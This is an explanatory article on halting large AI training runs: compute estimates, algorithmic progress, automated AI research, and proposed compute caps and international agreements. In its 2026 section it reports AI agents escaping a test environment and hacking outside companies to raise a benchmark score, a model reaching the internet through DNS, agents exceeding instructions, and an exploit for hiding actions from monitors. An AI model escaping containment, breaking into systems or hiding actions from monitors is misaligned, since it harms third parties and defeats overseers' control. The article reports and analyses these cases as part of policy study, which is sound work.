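# Halting large AI training runs to delay more capable coding assistants, and the problem of progress by smaller actors

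## Training runs, coding assistants and the terms of the debate

A halt on large AI training runs is a proposed policy under which developers would stop training any model that needs more than a set amount of computing power. One argument for it concerns coding assistants, which are AI systems that write, test and repair software. AI researchers do much of their work in software, so a good enough assistant helps its makers build a better one. Supporters of a halt fear that a few rounds of this could produce systems nobody can control. Critics answer that the limit would leave smaller actors (companies, university groups and individuals without the chips for such runs) free to look for better training methods. Once somebody finds those methods, training a model with the same abilities takes far less computing power and falls below the limit.

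Both sides are making claims about what computing power does in AI development, and about what can replace it.

### What developers spend compute on

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer feeds the model data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. For a language model, the data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations the computer performs during training. The usual unit is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, a single Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion FLOP/s performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

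AI companies use their chips for experiments, final training runs and inference. The experiments include trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. The final training run then produces the model that the company releases, and inference means running that finished model to get answers or work from it. A company can largely use the same chips for all three, so if it stopped final training runs, it could use its cluster for experiments or inference instead.

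In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. These figures cover only three companies, have wide error bars, and measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the operations performed than of the spending. The figures also exclude inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) includes an estimate that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between research and development and inference. If the 2024 proportion still held that year, final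 runs took roughly a twentieth of OpenAI's total compute.

A rule that stops only large final runs does not restrict most of a developer's compute, including the compute researchers use to look for better methods. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models already make this distinction by excluding exploratory research from the training compute that a company has to count.

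### How to estimate the size of a run

Developers often keep their training compute secret, but anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from can estimate it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper presenting its GPT-3 model, explains the count. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, another 4.

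Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Analysts use Nvidia's H100 chip, which peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s, as a common unit for cluster size. At half that speed, which the Commission assumes in its worked examples, 10,000 H100s finish the run in about 15 days. At a third of the peak, they take about three weeks.

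The formula is rough. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count for three of Meta's Llama 2 models that is 12 to 20% higher. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, found that estimates from the formula differed from estimates based on chips and running time by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, so a factor of 1.4 equals roughly three months of growth, which is tolerable for a rule that works in powers of ten.

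Newer training methods complicate the count further. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then N should include only the active ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Producing the attempts is inference, even though it happens during training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore estimates the compute for this stage by adding the compute used to generate the attempts to the compute used to learn from them.

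Running a model takes only 2 operations per parameter per token. For the 70-billion-parameter model that is 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the compute used to train it could generate about 45 trillion tokens of output. In practice the number is lower, because inference keeps chips less busy than training does. Still, anyone with enough chips to train a coding assistant can also run many copies of it.

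### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers train a model of a given ability with less compute. Suppose someone finds a way to train the same 70-billion-parameter model to the same ability on half the text. The run then takes 7.5 trillion tokens and 3.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two more improvements that each halve the compute bring it to about 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A group could then train the model in 15 days with 1,250 H100s instead of 10,000.

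Compute and algorithms can substitute for each other. As a first approximation, a model's ability depends on what researchers call effective compute, which is the number of operations used in training multiplied by how much the algorithms get out of each one. Doubling the number of chips therefore produces about the same model as making the algorithms twice as efficient. A limit in FLOP restricts only the number of operations, so models can still improve through better algorithms. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds as a first filter for regulators, concede that better algorithms weaken the link between any fixed threshold and the danger it is meant to indicate, though they expect this to happen gradually.

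Developers are already substituting better methods for some training compute in their products. Epoch AI found that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although earlier generations had each taken around a hundred times more than the one before. Post-training, the further training of an existing model to improve particular abilities, can have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Compute still matters. Epoch AI's analysts expected the growth of training runs to resume after GPT-5, since a developer with better methods and more chips beats one with only the methods. Finding better methods also takes experiments, which require compute. How much they require is one of the central questions in the dispute.

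### From coding assistant to AI researcher

Coding assistants range from programs that suggest the next line to ones that work alone for hours, but in every case a person supplies the goal. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the essay *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

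They also describe how an employee's tasks change with experience. A beginner repairs a button that has stopped working. A more senior employee hears that the network slows down under load and has to work out how to investigate. The most senior people decide what the team should build. According to Anthropic, Claude now handles tasks of the middle sort and can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it remains much weaker at choosing goals. An AI system that did research in the full sense would choose the question, design the test, judge the result and decide what follows from it. If it could do all of this well enough to design and build its own successor, the process would be called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic writes that nobody has reached this point and that it is not inevitable.

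One reason to expect coding assistants to lead to automated AI researchers is that they save time. Researchers who spend less of the day writing and repairing code can try more ideas, and some of those ideas go into the next assistant. Anthropic also claims that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. A system that is good at that loop is already doing a large part of AI research, whether or not it has good judgement about which problems matter. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how capable Claude looks, and much of its evidence comes from inside the company, but its description of AI research doesn't depend on either.

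Amdahl's law limits how much faster coding can speed up research, because the parts of a process that have not sped up hold back the whole. Suppose that coding takes half the time of a research project and an assistant makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even an assistant that wrote code instantly could at most double the project's speed. To go further, AI systems would also have to take over the other half, which includes waiting for experiments, reading results and choosing what to do next. Anthropic grants that the judgement behind that choice may never come from more compute and data, though it thinks this unlikely.

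### The debate of 2023

The public argument over halting large runs dates from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They feared a race to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. They did not mention coding assistants, and they said they were not calling for "a pause on AI development in general".

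The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" or explain how anyone would check it, and Fortune (2023) pointed out the second omission. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's staff gave a partial answer in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above some amount of compute, since most researchers regarded compute as a good proxy for a model's power. They added that the pause concerned only a very small pool of actors, and that six months was too short for others to catch up. The argument about catching up works only for a short pause, so anyone who wants a halt of several years needs a different one.

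The laboratories did not pause. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people concerned about AI risk publish, held a debate on the idea. Nearly all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant. Under the most concrete proposal, governments would ban models trained with more compute than GPT-4, allow smaller models or require a regulator to review them, monitor advanced chips, and refuse to export those chips to countries that did not join. Nobody defended the letter's six-month pause. Companies would need longer than that to prepare their next large training run anyway. Some participants preferred to save the pause until just before dangerous systems arrived, when researchers would have better models to study.

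Nora Belrose argued against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She expected a ban to push research into secret laboratories and countries with looser rules. She also expected legal laboratories to exploit the definition of a forbidden model, for instance by using fewer parameters more efficiently. Another concern was what people now call a compute overhang, in which chips and methods accumulate during a halt and could allow a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Belrose's predictions about politics and markets were not tested, because no pause followed.

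AI models have now passed the line at GPT-4. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of the code for Anthropic's own products. A halt could not easily remove these abilities. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open models, which anyone can download and run on a personal computer, match the abilities of the best models in less than a year. Since capable coding assistants already exist, the debate is now about whether anyone should train much more capable ones.

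There are three main positions on halting large training runs. Supporters want to stop the runs before more capable coding assistants exist, because once they do, research may move too fast for anyone to supervise. Opponents argue that a halt would fail or even backfire, because smaller actors would keep improving algorithms until they no longer needed a large run. Anthropic, which would like the world to have the option of a pause, shares a version of this worry. It warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. A third group agrees that smaller actors would carry on, and concludes that a halt must also cover the research that makes large runs unnecessary.

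## The case for halting large runs before more capable coding assistants exist

Governments could let AI development continue until somebody trains a model that can design a weapon or break into a power grid, and then forbid models of that kind. Supporters of an early halt think this would be too late. They want to stop at the coding assistant, although an assistant harms nobody directly. Their argument has five steps:

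1. The most capable coding assistants come from the largest training runs.
2. A capable enough assistant speeds up AI research, and could in time do the research itself.
3. Faster research produces catastrophically dangerous systems before developers and governments are ready for them.
4. Nobody can reliably contain such an assistant once it exists, because it runs on a few chips and anyone who holds it can copy it.
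5. The time to intervene is therefore before anyone trains the assistant.

The claim about the largest runs is only roughly true. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Samuel Hammond, who writes on AI policy, attributes most recent gains to longer post-training on older clusters, in a statement that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Still, the companies that made these models own some of the world's largest clusters. The steps about research and containment are more controversial.

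### From faster research to catastrophe

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives a careful account of how a research assistant could lead to disaster. The paper followed a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. By its definition, AI agents have automated most of a company's research and engineering when losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half the company's engineers and researchers.

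They also describe a more dangerous kind of agent, which can bring AI systems to catastrophic capabilities within about a year. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would need no more human help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give, and less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training.

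This could happen if agents improved their own algorithms and so became better at improving algorithms, or if they generated training data, learned from it, and then generated better data. Either way, safety measures could fall behind. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, government institutes tested models only before release, so a company could make a lot of progress internally before any official heard of it. Theft would also become more serious, because a stolen system could keep improving itself.

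Clymer and colleagues call both routes speculative and say that rapid improvement of this kind may never happen. They want developers to understand how their systems are trained and tested, detect agents that misuse compute, tell governments about new dangers and protect their software from theft. They don't propose a halt. So someone can accept that automated research is dangerous and still prefer securing the assistant to preventing its development.

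If a coding assistant needed close to 100 times the compute of a frontier training run to produce a dangerous successor, a compute limit could still stop the process after the assistant existed. The case for halting large runs before the assistant exists is therefore strongest if it could make fast progress with much less compute.

Hammond thinks that once AI systems handle the whole research process, a leap as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which now takes three to six months, could come at least once every 24 hours. He also mentions that a straight line through past release dates implies a new frontier model about every day by January 2027, though he doubts that daily releases would make sense. That extrapolation is weak evidence because it doesn't account for what slows research down. Hammond proposes that companies agree to leave time between large steps, which is much milder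 than a ban.

### Controlling training and controlling inference

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, makes the fullest case for intervening before the training run. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he asks whether governments that decide to restrain AI in the future will still be able to. He lists the developments that could prevent them from doing so, many of which he considers difficult or impossible to undo.

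Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" for any system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- It can cause catastrophic harm directly.
- It can substantially help to develop a system that causes such harm.
- Someone could modify it to cause such harm.
- Someone could modify it to help develop a system that does.

Barnett argues that a coding assistant with no dangerous knowledge of biology or weapons can still be catastrophically dangerous if it is good enough at AI research, because a government that allows the assistant may be unable to prevent what it goes on to build. He also expects developers to find such models especially tempting, because automating research looks less dangerous than, say, automating virus design.

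The definition is very broad, and its scope depends heavily on the word "substantially", since every useful programming tool helps AI researchers a little. Barnett gives no test for how much help is too much, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development on its own.

His second reason for acting early is that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. He estimates that the parameters of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them could hold that much, and a user would want a few more for working space. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips and the power supply to match more easily than they can find sixteen chips, which fit in a cupboard.

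Under the arrangement Barnett describes, states would prohibit training above a compute threshold and move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres. They would also track the production of new chips, restrict research that weakens the threshold, and let other countries verify compliance. People could keep using existing models, which he doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous. This makes the policy much cheaper, because businesses could keep the models they depend on.

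If somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model anyway, governments would have to control inference too. They could check chips for forbidden work, such as AI research, or verify that the chips run only approved models. They would also have to find and monitor every small cluster capable of running the dangerous model. Barnett thinks this might be prohibitively difficult. It would be especially hard if the model could do AI research, because it could find better algorithms through inference alone, leaving inspectors no large training run to detect.

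Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a trained model an unsolved problem. Ordinary training spreads copies of the parameters over many chips and saves intermediate versions. Even if the developer kept tamper-proof logs, somebody might extract the parameters by measuring physical signals from the hardware, and the developer could do this much more easily than an outsider. A government could destroy every copy and still have no way to prove it to a rival, which would then have a reason to keep its own model.

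Barnett sorts fifteen developments by how hard they would be to reverse, and rates five as almost impossible:

- continued algorithmic progress
- new training paradigms, and models that gain ability by running for longer
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI models that can keep themselves running without people

He considers six others difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips that nobody can track and society's growing dependence on AI. He considers the remaining four reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspections. These ratings are his own judgement, but the worst ones are easy to understand, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method or recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

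Barnett also marks which developments can cause which others. Eight of the other fourteen can lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, which can then lead to its release. Developing such a model also makes restrictions on research harder to enforce, because inspectors who interview human researchers would miss research done by AI. This is why he emphasizes preventing the training run so strongly.

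His recommendations are more modest than the theory suggests. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop monitoring technology, follow the abilities of new models and talk to each other, especially the United States and China. He says these steps don't amount to a halt. But he also thinks nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, and advises governments to act early. Anyone who takes that advice seriously, and expects the next generation of assistants to do much of the work of AI research, has a reason to stop before training them.

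### A halt that only buys time

Barnett admits that better algorithms could eventually make any limit on compute ineffective, for example if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Adam Scholl, who supports restrictions on AI hardware, thinks a laptop could probably, in principle, be used to train a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human.

Scholl supports limiting compute even though nobody is going to inspect every laptop. He says today's training methods are absurdly inefficient, so governments can slow AI down for now by banning AI data centres or powerful chips and leaving laptops alone. Such rules would be about as intrusive as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He thinks a ban on AI data centres might delay AI progress by years or even decades, and that it would be foolish to waste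 an easy opportunity that will not last.

A run that takes a cluster of 100,000 H100s three months would take one H100 about 25,000 years. Training methods would have to become about 100,000 times more efficient for a laptop as fast as an H100 to finish the run in three months.

Nobody knows whether methods can improve that much. People who think they can often point to the human brain, which learns with very little energy and data. But each person's brain starts with a structure shaped by evolution, an advantage that a model starting from random numbers doesn't have. If methods can't improve that much, a halt on large runs could last longer than Scholl expects.

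Scholl asks less of a halt than people usually do. It only has to last long enough for researchers to make real progress on keeping advanced AI under control, a problem he thinks they will probably have to solve eventually. In his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, argues similarly that even if AI systems do most of the safety research, they will need time to do it. He thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, and that governments have real leverage because AI depends on large amounts of compute from a narrow supply chain. He also worries that restraint could concentrate power or help authoritarian states, and he wants safety work to continue alongside it.

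### What AI companies did in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies endorsed part of this reasoning in a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

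In the open letter that thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories began by saying that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to control the speed of automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down later, but didn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Their position is close to Barnett's recommendations and far from an immediate halt.

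Senator Bernie Sanders asked for a halt in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta soon afterwards. He reminded them that all three companies had promised to stop or delay development if they couldn't make their models safe enough, and said the time had come to do so.

OpenAI had already paused some training by then, for a different reason. On 21 July it revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety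 after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that the model contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* instead linked the pause to agents that went beyond their instructions on US government websites.

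The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference with its frontier models on 1 October, according to the statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had therefore stopped people and agents inside the company from running the models, which Barnett considers very difficult for governments to do. OpenAI could do this because it knew where its copies were and wanted to stop them. A government has neither advantage when it tries to control a hostile developer or a model that strangers have downloaded.

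OpenAI then continued training under tighter controls. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for the company's frontier models and tests in which its strongest models tried to break out. In November the company introduced Control Room, which can stop a model anywhere in its research systems within 35 seconds. But The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

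On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large amount of text. In the passage that StanislavKrym quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei said the company wanted better protection for the model's parameters and better alignment, which means making the model behave as its developers intend. He added that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

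The delay was still in force in early December, and Anthropic had said it would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, but smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that these projects would make up for some of the lost time (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

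OpenAI paused to contain its agents, and Anthropic paused to train its next model more safely. None of these pauses was meant to prevent a better coding assistant, and both companies kept selling coding tools. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. On 2 December OpenAI agreed to make its GPT-6 models, including the more capable Astra, available to more developers through Grok Build, a coding tool owned by SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections on how customers use the models, but the deal still spreads coding ability.

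Another of Anthropic's measures comes closer to the argument for a halt. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for capabilities research, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

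Amodei shares Barnett's worry about the feedback between assistants and research, but he would let companies train the assistant and then control how they use it. Someone would have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research and check what the model does inside the company. The rule also would not bind a thief who copied the parameters during the waiting period. But a waiting period lets researchers examine the actual model before it helps build another, which they can't do if nobody has trained it.

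Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams's *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. He also prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Under such thresholds, regulators could block a model that had become too capable for its safety measures. From Barnett's point of view, this is a problem because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and the model already exists by the time anyone can measure them.

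The pauses were short partly because each company acted alone. Carlsmith notes that a developer can slow down without falling behind only for as long as its lead. Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of a typical lead, but far shorter than the years that supporters of a halt have in mind.

Companies or countries may still be able to stop together. In an invented example from Carlsmith, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, you have a reason to rush too. But if you expect it to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you may well prefer to hold back. A race therefore need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The AI safety researcher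 Geoffrey Irving thinks the danger is already so great that frontier developers should stop even without an agreement, partly because one stopping would make it easier for others.

Each side has to know that the other has stopped before it can act on such an expectation. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will be able to see when pretraining starts. Anthropic probably did move something, since it had disclosed a delay to investors in October, but outsiders can't check the dates. Barnett's monitored data centres are meant to provide evidence that outsiders can check.

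### Whether the dangerous assistants already exist

One objection is that a halt would come too late. Coding assistants already do much of the programming at AI companies, millions of people can use them, and halting new training runs would not take them away. If an assistant counts as catastrophically dangerous because it helps build dangerous systems, current assistants may already count.

Barnett answers that existing systems are not yet catastrophically dangerous. Hammond describes what could change that. He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, since companies have automated part of their software engineering, but he thinks automating the whole research process would be different in kind. People now choose the experiments and check the results, and new models arrive slowly enough for researchers to study them. An assistant that did all the work could remove those delays. A halt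 might still prevent such an assistant, though it would come too late to prevent the existing ones.

This reply is reasonable, but it depends on a cutoff that nobody can locate. Barnett offers no measurement showing that current models fall below it. His definition also includes models that someone could modify into dangerous ones, and post-training can add a lot of ability to an existing model with much less compute than training a new one. In August, as thezvi noted, OpenAI invoked the "critical" threshold in its safety rules for Astra and locked the model down. That makes a general assurance about existing systems harder to accept without tests, though it doesn't show that Astra can automate AI research.

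How people access a model also matters. Customers who use Astra through a coding tool don't receive its parameters, so OpenAI could still restrict or withdraw it, which nobody could do with an open-weight model. If tests showed that a current model could already carry AI research forward alone, then by Barnett's reasoning a halt on large training runs would no longer be enough, and governments would have to control the chips that run the model.

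## Where the compute limit would be set and what it would count

Governments already use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. The main laws in Europe and the United States impose duties on developers of large models, but they don't forbid a training run because of its size. Proposals for a halt would ban training runs above a compute threshold, and the proposed thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand.

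### Thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, protect it against cyberattacks and disclose how much energy it uses, according to *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

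California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Developers of models above that threshold must publish safety information about each new one and report serious incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

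These numbers are much higher than the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the strictest proposed ban would begin. When MIRI published its reasons for that limit, one reader warned that officials might dismiss it because models trained with that much compute don't count as frontier models under current rules. The reader also suspected that lawmakers had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than from an analysis of safety. MIRI agreed in its reply.

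### The proposed caps

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and gives numerical limits for four. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, including Barnett, proposes the lowest limit. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would allow runs a thousand times larger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit in between.

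| Proposal | Ban on training above | Monitoring, reporting or licence above | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP; monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP (disputable) | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s; licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
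| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s; reporting above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is disputable. Their paper gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a ceiling that regulatory proposals cite, and crossing it triggers closer scrutiny, not a ban. They do want to prevent runs above some limit, and Koopmanschap helped write both papers, so the comparison may reflect what they had in mind, but they don't argue for 10²⁵ over any other number.

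Scher and colleagues set their limit below the compute used to train current frontier models. They argue that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and that a limit set too high could result in a catastrophe, while one set too low would lose the world some useful models. They also suspect that current frontier models are already close to some dangerous abilities, including AI research, and they expect better methods to make a run of any given size more capable by the time an agreement comes into force. MIRI openly calls the limit a gamble, because 10²⁴ FLOP might still be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins.

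The lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, has a more practical basis. It is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve a run in writing. They would see the code and data, and check that the developer used only methods on an approved list.

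The limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is mainly for models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them open-weight. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but think governments could stop anyone from modifying them on a large scale.

Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute but writes for himself, set his training cap at 10²⁷ FLOP because that was larger than any training run as of March 2025. He wants a hard barrier against superintelligence, and says a higher or lower number might prove better as researchers learn how ability grows with compute. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption unless the limit is quite low. To deal with AI of that kind, he relies on licences and on making companies legally liable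 for harm. Miotti and colleagues propose the same training cap, but Aguirre describes their plan as more centralised, with all frontier development going through a single international body.

A limit this low had been proposed before MIRI's agreement. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP on the grounds that the vast majority of AI development needed far less. That was true of the field as a whole, but GPT-4 had already used about twenty times the proposed limit.

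### How many chips each limit allows

Scher and colleagues write that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At peak 16-bit speed, sixteen of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second:

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

The estimate therefore assumes that the chips run at full speed the whole time. In practice they spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other. At 40% of peak speed, the same run takes about 18 days. Over a year the sixteen chips then perform

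16 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

The agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. In a year, one such cluster could do twenty runs of 10²² FLOP, each large enough to require approval. It could reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in six months, but would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's figure is 730 days, which assumes the chips run at full speed). The cluster limit would therefore make the ban fairly hard to evade, but not the approval rule. MIRI admits that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s anyway.

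For larger runs, it is easier to fix the training time and calculate how many chips a developer needs. The table assumes 90 days of training, with chips running at 40% of peak speed.

| Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 3 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 33 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 |

MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP training run costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would cost about a billion. A cap at 10²⁷ would therefore restrict only a few very rich companies and governments. Lowering it to 10²⁴ would also restrict many ordinary firms and some universities.

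The lower cap is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can still find most facilities with 10,000 H100s that aren't deliberately hidden, mainly because satellites can see the cooling equipment. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and doesn't look distinctive. Breaking a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would take only a few hundred chips running for three months, while breaking one at 10²⁶ FLOP with 10,000 chips would take almost ten months.

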